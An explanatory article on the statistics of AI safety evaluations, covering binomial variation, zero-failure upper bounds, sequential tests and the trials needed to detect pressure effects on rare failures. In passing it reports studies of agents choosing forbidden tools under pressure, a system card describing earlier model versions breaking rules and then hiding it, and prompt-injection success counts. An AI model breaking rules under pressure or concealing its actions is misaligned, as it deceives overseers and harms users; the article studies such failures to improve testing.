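# Statistical power for detecting rare, high-stakes failures in AI evaluations

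## The question and the statistics it needs

Before releasing an AI model, developers and outside testers run it on prepared test cases and count how often it does something harmful or forbidden. Statistical power is the probability that such a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. Power limits these tests most when failures are rare, because a few hundred runs may contain few or none. The problem is worse when testers want to know whether the model fails more often under pressure, such as a deadline, a threat or a large reward.

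Suppose a tester runs a model on the same tasks 200 times under a threatening deadline and 200 times without one. The model fails three times with the deadline and once without it. To tell whether the deadline makes the model less safe, the tester needs to know how much counts this small vary by chance.

A trial is one run of the model on one test case, which either ends in a failure or doesn't. The failure rate is the probability, under stated conditions, that a trial ends in the failure the tester is counting. The pressure condition adds urgency, threat, reward or scarcity to each test case, such as the deadline in the example, and leaves the task otherwise unchanged. The baseline condition is the same test case without the added pressure. The pressure effect is the difference or ratio between the two failure rates. In the example, the observed rates are 1.5% with the deadline and 0.5%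 without it, so the observed effect is one percentage point, or a factor of three.

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) built a large test of this kind in *PropensityBench*. They gave a model a simulated workplace task and two tools that could each finish it, one safe and one that the instructions forbade. The safe tool always returned an error, so the model had to keep failing or break the rule. Meanwhile, increasingly urgent messages applied one of six kinds of pressure, including time, money and scarce resources. The baseline had no pressure. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) lists similar conditions that agents meet in ordinary work: tight budgets, deadlines and unreliable tools.

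A failure count means little unless the tester states what counts as one trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts, or about 1.2%. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, for a total of 1,640, and did not publish how many of those were harmful. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users experience. Kaur applies the same rule to human attackers, counting a hundred probes that an expert sends in one sitting as a single trial when each probe is based on the previous reply.

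### Why very low rates matter

A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would be excellent for spelling mistakes but may be far too high for a failure that does great harm, because the damage depends on the rate multiplied by the number of uses. At a million uses, that rate means about ten failures. If every use carries the same rate p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which exceeds 99.99% for a million uses. A tester who runs 200 trials of the same model has a 0.2% chance of seeing a failure.

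This mismatch of scale is normal. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. At one billion queries a day, the same failure rate of 1 in 100,000 produces 10,000 failures daily.

Developers report rates this low and lower. In its April 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described cases where earlier versions of the model broke a rule and then hid it. Its monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model so far, but also probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model does more damage when it fails, and people give it harder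 work with less supervision, so expected harm can rise even when the failure rate falls.

According to the same document, Anthropic's routine behavioural tests had not given the company a clear sense of how severe these failures could be, because it was hard to imitate long sessions on networked computers in the tests. Running the same tests ten times as often would probably not have helped.

### How far counts scatter by chance

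The standard model for counting failures makes two assumptions. The failure rate p is constant from trial to trial, and trials are independent, so that the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another. The number of failures k in n trials then follows the binomial distribution:

P(k failures) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. The number of failures has a mean of np and a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). With a 1% failure rate and 200 trials, the mean is 2 failures and the standard deviation is about 1.4.

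The table gives the probability of each count in 200 trials for three true failure rates.

| True failure rate | 0 failures | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 37% | 37% | 18% | 6% | 2% |
| 1% | 13% | 27% | 27% | 18% | 14% |
| 1.5% | 5% | 15% | 22% | 23% | 35% |

A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 13% chance of no failures in 200 trials and a 14% chance of four or more. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model in the same way and report failure rates of 0% and 2%. In the deadline example, a model that failed at a rate of 1% in both conditions would quite often produce three failures in one set of 200 trials and one in the other. A model whose true rate under pressure was 1.5% would fail at most once in about a fifth of such sets.

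Published results often give readers no way to judge this scatter. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found error bars "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer evaluations. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures on frontier models, Kaur found only one result reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

Both assumptions of the binomial model are questionable. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), failures were concentrated in a few prompts: 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failure in three samples, while several prompts failed all three times. If every pair had the same failure rate, that rate would have been about 6.5%, and only one pair in roughly 3,600 would have failed all three times.

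This variation does not matter if each trial uses a new test case drawn at random, because p is then the average failure rate. It is a problem when a tester runs a few cases many times and counts each run as independent evidence. Trials that share a case tend to fail together, so 200 of them may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent trials.

### Testing a difference

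The null hypothesis is that there is no effect, which in this example means that the deadline leaves the failure rate unchanged. If so, each of the four failures was equally likely to occur in either condition, like a coin toss. The failures could then be divided between the conditions in 16 equally likely ways, five of which put at least three failures in the pressure condition. Chance alone would therefore produce a result at least this lopsided in this direction 31% of the time.

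That 31% is a P value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the calculation hold. The significance level is the threshold the tester sets for the P value in advance, usually 5%, and it is also the probability of reporting an effect when there is none. The 31% is far above that threshold. With only four failures in total, even a split of four to none would have given a P value of 1 in 16, or 6%, which is still above 5%.

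So the 400 trials do not show whether the deadline raises the failure rate. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a large P value means only that the data would not be unusual under the null hypothesis, and the same data may fit many other hypotheses just as well. If the deadline truly tripled the rate, from 0.5% to 1.5%, an exact one-sided test at the 5% level with 200 trials per condition would have only about an 8% chance (its power) of detecting the increase.

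A confidence interval gives the range of failure rates reasonably compatible with the data. For three failures in 200, the 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 4.3%, and for one failure in 200, from 0.01% to 2.8%. The 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true rate over many valid uses of the procedure, not the probability that a particular interval contains it. Greenland and colleagues consider power useful for designing a study but much less useful for interpreting one, for which a confidence interval is better.

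Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a real comparison much like the invented one, but between two models, Fable 5.1 and the earlier Opus 5, rather than two conditions. An automated attacker made 2,800 prompt injection attempts (hostile instructions planted in material the model reads) on each model. Two attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5. Anthropic called the difference "not distinguishable from noise". The coin calculation supports this, since chance would split seven successes at least this unevenly, in either direction, 45% of the time. Even this calculation may overstate the evidence for a difference, because all five successes against Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios.

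### Two kinds of error and what they cost

A type I error, or false positive, means finding an effect that does not exist. A type II error, or false negative, means failing to find one that does. Power is one minus the probability of a type II error. According to *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, planners of medical studies conventionally accept a 5% chance of a type I error and a 20% chance of a type II error.

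In a release decision, a false positive delays the release and may lead to retraining against a weakness the model does not have. A false negative means releasing a model that fails more often under threats or time pressure. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes the 5% significance level as an arbitrary choice with a long tradition, and recommends setting the level by the consequences of a false positive. The usual 5% level and 80% power allow a 20% chance of a false negative, four times the chance of a false positive. That ratio is defensible when a false positive means declaring a useless drug effective, but it looks backwards when a false negative means missing a catastrophic failure of an AI system.

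Kaur's release rule depends on L, the harm from releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm from a needless delay. Release makes sense only once the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/L. If L = 100 and the tester starts at even odds, a test without failures justifies release only if that result is at most 1/100 as probable for an unsafe model as for an acceptable one. If an unsafe model fails in 1% of trials and an acceptable one in 0.5%, the tester needs 915 trials without a failure. For rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, the tester needs 92,097.

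### Three questions that need different numbers of trials

People who ask whether a model is safe under pressure may be asking any of three questions, and a test large enough to answer one can be far too small to answer another.

One is how high the failure rate could be. This concerns a single condition, and the answer is an upper bound. For a bound of 1% at 95% confidence, Kaur gives 299 trials without a failure, since a model with a true rate of 1% would get through that many cleanly just under 5% of the time. (The "rule of three" is a shortcut for the same calculation.)

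Another question is whether pressure raises the failure rate. Answering it requires estimating two rates, both subject to random variation, and the difference between them may be smaller than either. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 trials in each group, for 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% under pressure takes the same number. The total is about 9,300 trials, roughly thirty times as many as the simple bound requires.

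A two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction, is prudent here because pressure does not reliably make models behave worse. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by AI agents, raising the stakes or threatening the agent's existence had less influence than making the forbidden shortcut more useful. *GAIN* (2026) compared people and models on decisions where following a norm got in the way of a goal. An offer of personal gain nearly doubled the share of people who broke the norm, from 10.9% to 20.1%. The same offer made the language models break the norm less often, and GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss did so at rates between 0.6% and 4.0%.

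The last question is whether some models or scenarios are more sensitive to pressure than others. Sehwag and colleagues found that the tendency to pick the forbidden tool rose faster with pressure in some models than in others. Testing for such a difference in rare failures means comparing two pressure effects, which combines the sampling error of four failure rates. Suppose pressure doubles one model's rate from 0.5% to 1% and leaves a second model's at 0.5%. By the same method as before, showing that the two models differ takes about 7,800 trials in each of the four groups, or about 31,000 in total.

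Only a direct test of the difference between two models' effects can show that the effects differ. Getting a significant result for only one model when each is tested separately does not show that one is sensitive and the other robust. Greenland and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary trials that observe exactly the same effect but have P values of 0.13 and 0.003, because one has twice the standard error of the other.

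Sports analysts have asked for decades whether particular players do better or worse when a game is at stake, as in baseball's dispute over clutch hitting. Each player has few high-pressure attempts to count, and a tester with a few hundred pressure trials per model has much the same problem.

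## What a test with no failures shows

A tester needs trials in only one condition to put an upper bound on a failure rate, and the arithmetic is simplest when no trial fails. The observed rate is then 0%, which is a poor guide to the risk, because a model that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has an 82% chance of completing 200 trials without a failure.

### The zero-failure bound

If every trial fails independently with probability p, a run of n trials contains no failures with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability has fallen to exactly 5%:

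(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model passes all 200 trials in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1.49%. A model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and stated it for samples of more than 30 patients. With fewer trials, the estimate is somewhat too high. After 20 trials without a failure, the rule gives 15%, while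 the exact bound is 13.9%.

Solving the equation for n gives the number of clean trials a tester needs to exclude a given rate.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean trials at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more trials, while ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

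An example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand shows how little a short clean record can establish. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits it. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. Even with the old agent, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

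The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true failure rate may be far lower. Even a perfectly safe model would get a bound of 1.49% from 200 trials. The bound applies only to the conditions tested, and it is too low if the trials tend to fail together.

### Allowing for a few failures

If k of n trials fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time. For low rates, this bound is a constant divided by n, as in the rule of three, and only the constant changes with k. The rule therefore stays simple when there are failures, although *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises it for losing its simplicity in that case.

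| Failures | Upper bound | Trials needed for a bound of 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 773 | 99% | 46% |

A model passes a test if it has no more than the stated number of failures. In every row, a model with a true failure rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing, so all four tests are equally strict about unsafe models. They differ in how often they reject safe ones. The 299-trial test rejects about a quarter of models with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit. A model needs a true rate below about 0.075% to have an 80% chance of passing it. A developer who expects an occasional failure may therefore prefer to run 473 trials and allow one.

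### Exact intervals and the normal approximation

The same reasoning gives a two-sided interval, which statisticians call the exact or Clopper-Pearson interval. At 95% confidence, its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is about 3.7/n. The two-sided upper limit is higher than the one-sided bound from the same data. For 20 trials with no failures, *Physical AI (2026)*, a survey of robotics, calculates an upper limit of 13.9% for the one-sided bound and 16.8% for the two-sided interval. Readers can't tell which calculation a report used if it gives only "95% confidence".

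Many evaluations use a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n) for an observed rate r. With no failures, r and the standard error are both zero, so the interval is 0% to 0%, as if the tester had proved that the model never fails. With one failure in 200, the formula gives an interval of −0.5% to 1.5%, while the exact interval is 0.01% to 2.8%.

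The simple formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The approximation is poor when few failures are expected, because the count cannot go below zero and its distribution is lopsided. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals based on the theorem on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even at 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

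Rare failures make the shortfall much worse. If the true rate is 0.5%, 37% of 200-trial tests contain no failures. For each of those tests, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which misses the true rate, so its intervals can contain the true rate at most 63% of the time. The full title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper warns against using the formula with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but no fixed number of trials makes it safe for rare failures. At a true rate of 0.01%, 81% of tests with 2,100 trials contain no failures.

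As a replacement, Bowyer and colleagues prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an improved approximation, because exact intervals are usually wider than necessary. That advice is sensible for comparing benchmark scores, but the exact calculation is better for an upper bound after a run with no failures. The one-sided Wilson bound for 200 trials without a failure is 1.33%, but a model with that failure rate would have a 6.8% chance of producing such a run, rather than the intended 5%.

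### Many kinds of failure

Testers usually look for more than one kind of failure. Suppose they run 20 separate tests of 299 trials each, one for each kind, and the true rate of every kind is 1%. Each test has about a 5% chance of finding no failures, but the chance that at least one of the 20 finds none is 64%. The developer could then wrongly declare the model safe from that kind of failure.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) applies standard corrections for running several tests. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error among the tests. With 20 tests, each gets 0.25% and needs 597 trials without a failure instead of 299.

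The correction is unnecessary if the tester checks every trial for all 20 kinds of failure and finds none. The bound of 3/n then applies to their combined rate, which the rate of any single kind cannot exceed.

### How far a clean result should move a belief

An upper bound leaves open how much a clean result should count in a decision. Kaur approaches this by comparing two hypotheses, that the model fails at an unsafe rate and that it fails at an acceptable rate, which in most of the examples is half as high. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. For a clean run of n trials it is

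[(1 − unsafe rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^n

Multiplying the odds before the test that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. The table gives the ratio for 520 trials, the number of prompts in AdvBench, a widely cited adversarial set.

| Unsafe rate (the acceptable rate is half) | Ratio after no failures | Ratio after exactly one |
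|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

If an unsafe model would fail 1% of the time, a test with no failures cuts the odds that the tested model is unsafe by a factor of about 14. If it would fail only 0.01% of the time, the same result barely changes the odds, because an unsafe model would almost certainly have no failures either. At that rate, a single failure would change the odds far more, nearly doubling them.

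A clean run and a single failure carry equal weight at an unsafe rate of about 0.69/n, which is 0.13% for 520 trials. Above that rate, according to Kaur, the clean run is the stronger evidence. This is correct but easy to misread, because above about 0.27% a single failure is also evidence that the model is acceptable. At an unsafe rate of 1%, for example, a tester should expect about five failures in 520 trials from an unsafe model and between two and three from an acceptable one, so a single failure fits the acceptable model better. Between about 0.13% and 0.27%, one failure counts against the model, but less strongly than a clean run would count in its favour.

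The results also depend on setting the acceptable rate at half the unsafe one. With that choice, one failure can at most double the odds that the system is unsafe. If the unsafe rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is a hundred times lower, one failure in 520 trials multiplies those odds by about 60, while 520 trials with no failures still cut them by less than half.

Kaur then asks when an affordable test can be convincing at all. If a tester can run at most N trials and wants a clean run to reduce the odds to a fraction t of what they were, the unsafe rate must be at least about

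−ln t / (N × (1 − acceptable rate / unsafe rate))

Even if the largest affordable test, with 100,000 trials, finds no failures, the result may not meet a requirement as weak as halving the odds that the system is unsafe. When the acceptable failure rate is half the unsafe rate, the result falls short if the unsafe rate is below about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000 trials.

The value of t is 1 divided by the product of the starting odds that the model is unsafe and L, the harm ratio in the release rule described earlier, so t falls as a wrong release becomes more harmful. At an unsafe rate of 1% and even starting odds, raising L from 100 to 10,000 only increases the clean trials needed from 915 to 1,829, because the number of trials grows with the logarithm of L. With L at 100 and starting odds of one to ten, 458 trials are enough. The unsafe rate matters far more than L or the starting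 odds, since a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials.

Kaur also checked the sizes of eight published test sets. Seven contain the 299 prompts needed to exclude a failure rate of 1%, but none contains the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of showing no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts, and a 73.1% chance on StrongREJECT's 313. Even on the largest set, a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench, it would show no failures 12.2% of the time.

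The audit uses only the number of prompts in each test set, and Kaur assumes the failure rates. Two of the eight sets are not designed to provoke harmful answers: SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz, and XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. A clean result on either would not bound the rate of harmful behaviour, however many prompts the set contained. Kaur's single-author preprint presents the mathematics as elementary and long known. Its conclusions about sample size follow directly from the binomial formula, so they do not depend on the paper's authority.

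Besides running more trials, testers can strengthen a clean result by using attacks that succeed much more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. Kaur's formula also works for attacks that adapt to the model's replies, if each complete attack counts as one trial. Suppose such an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed attack then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts do at an unsafe rate of 0.1%. If the attack also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would divide the odds by only 1.5. These figures are illustrative. To measure the 90%, testers would have to try the attack on a model they know to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report doing so.

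### Predicting the next clean run

Bayesian statistics can turn a clean record into a prediction. The tester starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the results. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After n clean trials, the probability that the next m are also clean is then

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half. After 200 clean trials, the chance of another 200 is 50.1%, and the chance of a million uses without a failure is 0.02%.

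*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the same result for software that runs continuously. It addresses standards such as the one for civil aircraft, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If testers start with no knowledge of the failure rate and see no failures during a test, there is an even chance that the software will run for at least as long again without failing. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, they would need to test for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, and see no failures.

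The uniform prior is hard to defend as a description of anyone's beliefs, because it gives half its weight to failure rates above 50%, which nobody would expect of a released drug or a commercial AI model. Other priors that statisticians use to express ignorance give different limits. For the contrast agent, the 95% limit is 1.8% with the uniform prior and about 1.1% with the Jeffreys prior, another common choice. Winkler and colleagues show that still other priors give limits arbitrarily close to zero. The choice of prior would hardly matter if there were many failures, but it has a large effect when there are none.

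Winkler and colleagues recommend using existing knowledge about the risk instead. They start from the old agent's risk of 0.15% and assume a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 clean cases, the 95% limit is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three limit. Most of that reduction comes from the assumptions, so the limit is only as reliable as they are.

Littlewood and Strigini worked out how strong such assumptions would have to be for very reliable software. Suppose the software must have an even chance of running for a million hours without a failure, and the testers have seen it run for 1,000 hours without one. In one of their examples, testers who conclude that the software meets this requirement must already have believed, before the test, that it had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. In their other example the figure is 49.9%, so in both cases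 the test contributed almost nothing to the conclusion.

A strong prior therefore needs its own evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini found each of the usual sources too weak. One source is the developer's record with similar products. If ten earlier products all met the requirement, the same formula gives the next one only an 11/12 chance of meeting it, even assuming that it is similar enough to the others to count. They knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software. A developer who argues from the good behaviour of its previous AI model has the same difficulty, since retraining can change behaviour in unintended ways.

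Engineers can also calculate a system's reliability from the reliability of its parts. Two independent safeguards that each miss one failure in 1,000 would together miss one in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which programs that separate teams wrote for the same task failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A mathematical proof avoids the need to count failures, but it applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real system or its environment.

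Improving a trusted design in small steps is more promising, provided that each version runs long enough to build up a record. But a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident that it hasn't except another long run without failures. Likewise, a developer who retrains a model after each failure needs a new run of clean trials and can't keep counting those of the old version.

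Combining all these sources helps, but they think it falls far short of closing a gap of several orders of magnitude. They suggest designing the surrounding system so that safety does not depend on near-perfect software. British nuclear guidelines of the time took this approach. Plants also needed separate safety mechanisms because no one could assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

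In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their argument but rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit. What testers can establish depends on the system and on how much testing they can afford. Computers had by then become fast enough to simulate very long tests, so the doubt was now about whether the test equipment and the program that decides what counts as a failure were reliable.

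A cautious upper bound on an error rate can make a danger look smaller when someone uses it in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 4,300 on the false-positive rate. At that rate, the chance that she had the disorder was less than 2%, because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result more likely to be false. Winkler and colleagues preferred their average estimate of 1 in 14,000, based on what they knew of the test, which put her chance at about 5%.

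### Tasks that an agent can attempt many times

Some tests measure whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with many steps, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. Complete successes are rare, so testers may divide the task into milestones and run the agent a few times from a prepared state before each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated what a clean record means in such a test, where "clean" means that the agent never passed a milestone.

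The agent's chance of finishing depends on how much progress it loses when an attempt fails. Suppose it has a small probability p of passing each of k milestones and can make B attempts. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs k successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about B × p^k. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about (B × p)^k / k!, which grows much faster with the number of attempts.

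One of their examples has four milestones, with ten clean runs at each. The tester wants 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. If mistakes erase all progress, the record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports it for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared state, an assumption the test does not check.

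### Stopping early

A tester who plans 299 trials and sees one failure might continue to 473 and pass the model if no second failure appears. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing under either plan alone, but a 7.6% chance when the plans are combined, because it has two opportunities to pass. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine? (2025)*, a paper on comparing robot control programs, warns that adding trials to a fixed-size test can become unintentional p-hacking, which means repeating an analysis until the result looks significant.

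Sequential tests avoid the problem by setting a stopping rule in advance instead of a number of trials. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each trial, the tester calculates how probable the results so far would be if the model were acceptable and how probable they would be if it were unsafe, then divides the first probability by the second. The test ends when this ratio is high enough to pass the model or low enough to reject it.

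The ratio starts at 1. If the unsafe rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.1%, each clean trial multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, an increase of about 0.9%, and each failure divides it by ten. If the tester passes the model when the ratio reaches 20, an unsafe model has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever passing. If the tester rejects the model when the ratio falls to 0.2, an acceptable model has at most a 1 in 5 chance of being rejected.

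In the sequential test, a model with no failures passes after 332 trials, 30% fewer than the 473 in the fixed test that allows one failure. A failure in the first 77 trials ends the sequential test with a rejection. A model whose first failure comes later can still pass at trial 587 if it has no others. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes the sequential test about 89% of the time, close to the 92% for the fixed test.

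Bukkapatnam and Karuturi claim a similar saving for this kind of test, with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the dangerous capability is absent. The size of their saving depends on which fixed test they use for comparison, and that test cannot be the 299-trial one that allows no failures. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove a minimum for the expected number of trials on a model that never fails. It applies to every test that keeps to its stated error rate, including tests that adapt as they go. For a single failure rate, the minimum equals the ordinary zero-failure number before rounding up. Sequential testing can therefore shorten a test that allows occasional failures, but it cannot show that a flawless model's failure rate is below 1% in fewer than about 299 trials.

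Early stopping can save far more trials when the aim is to estimate an ordinary benchmark score. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that its early-stopping tool, optstop, saved 57% to 97% of planned trials on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond without affecting the estimated scores. An average score can stabilize long before the test ends, whereas ruling out even a low failure rate takes a minimum number of trials without a failure.

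Stopping early saves the most trials when the model fails often. A tester who allows no failures can stop at the first one. If the true failure rate is 1%, the test ends after 95 trials on average, counting the few tests that run to the full 299. If the true rate is 5%, the average is 20.

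## How many trials show that pressure raises the rate

If 299 trials under a deadline produce no failures, they can show that a model fails less than 1% of the time under that deadline. To learn whether the deadline raises the failure rate, a tester also has to run trials without it, since the model might fail just as rarely there. The number of trials needed depends on how often the model fails and how small an increase the tester wants to detect.

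### The formula for comparing two rates

Let p1 be the failure rate in the baseline condition and p2 the rate under pressure. The tester needs this many trials in each condition:

n per condition = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

With n trials in each condition, the observed difference between the two rates has a standard error of √([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n). The part in square brackets measures chance variation.

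The two z terms add up to the number of standard errors the true difference must span. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, an observed difference is significant when it is at least z_α/2 = 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short about half the time, so the power would be only 50%. Adding z_β = 0.84 standard errors raises the power to 80%. The true difference must therefore be 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives the formula. The first factor is then 2.80², or about 7.85. For 90% power it is 10.5, which means a third more trials.

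For a rise from 1% to 2%, the bracket is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295 and the squared difference is 0.0001. Their ratio is 295, and multiplying it by 7.85 gives 2,316 trials per condition. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 trials per condition, and detecting a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% takes about 235,000. In each case, one condition needs nearly eight times as many trials as ruling out the baseline rate with a run of no failures.

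### Failures matter more than trials

These three results have something in common. In each, the tester should expect about 24 failures in the baseline condition and 47 under pressure. When rates are low, 1 − p is almost 1, so the bracket is nearly p1 + p2. Writing r for the ratio p2/p1 and multiplying n by p1 gives the expected number of baseline failures:

baseline failures = 7.85 × (1 + r) / (r − 1)²

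The number of failures needed to detect the effect does not depend on the underlying failure rate. The pressure condition should produce r times as many failures as the baseline condition in the same number of trials, and the evaluation needs enough trials to produce the required number of failures.

| Ratio r | Baseline failures | Failures under pressure | Trials per condition, baseline rate 1% | Baseline rate 0.1% | Baseline rate 0.01% |
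|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 78 | 118 | 7,750 | 78,400 | 785,000 |
| 2 | 24 | 47 | 2,316 | 23,500 | 235,000 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 15 | 282 | 2,930 | 29,400 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 | 97 | 1,060 | 10,600 |

Detecting a 50% relative increase from a baseline failure rate of 1% takes many more trials than detecting a tenfold increase from a baseline of 0.1%. A test with a few hundred trials per condition can therefore detect only pressures that raise the failure rate many times over.

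The rule overstates the requirement when failures are common, because 1 − p is then well below 1. Detecting an increase from 10% to 20% takes 197 trials per condition, with about 20 baseline failures instead of 24. Detecting an increase from 20% to 40% takes 79 trials per condition, with about 16 baseline failures.

The formula's normal approximation is close in the last two rows, although such approximations are hard to trust when a condition should produce only one to three failures. With the failures in those rows, an exact test has a power of 78% to 79%. The tester should still use an exact test to analyse the results, because such small counts can produce only a few different outcomes.

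A tester who plans for a baseline rate of 1% when the true rate is 0.2% will collect only a fifth of the expected failures. To avoid this shortfall, the tester can fix the number of failures in advance instead of the number of trials. The tester runs the two conditions in equal batches until the total number of failures reaches a target, such as 71 to detect a doubling of the rate, and only then compares the conditions. This doesn't bias the test, because the decision to stop depends only on the total. However, the number of trials needed is uncertain and may be enormous for a very safe model.

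Using harder scenarios, in which the model fails more often, also reduces the number of trials needed. Detecting a doubling from 10% to 20% takes less than a tenth as many trials as detecting a doubling from 1% to 2%. But pressure may not multiply the failure rate by the same factor in hard scenarios as in ordinary ones.

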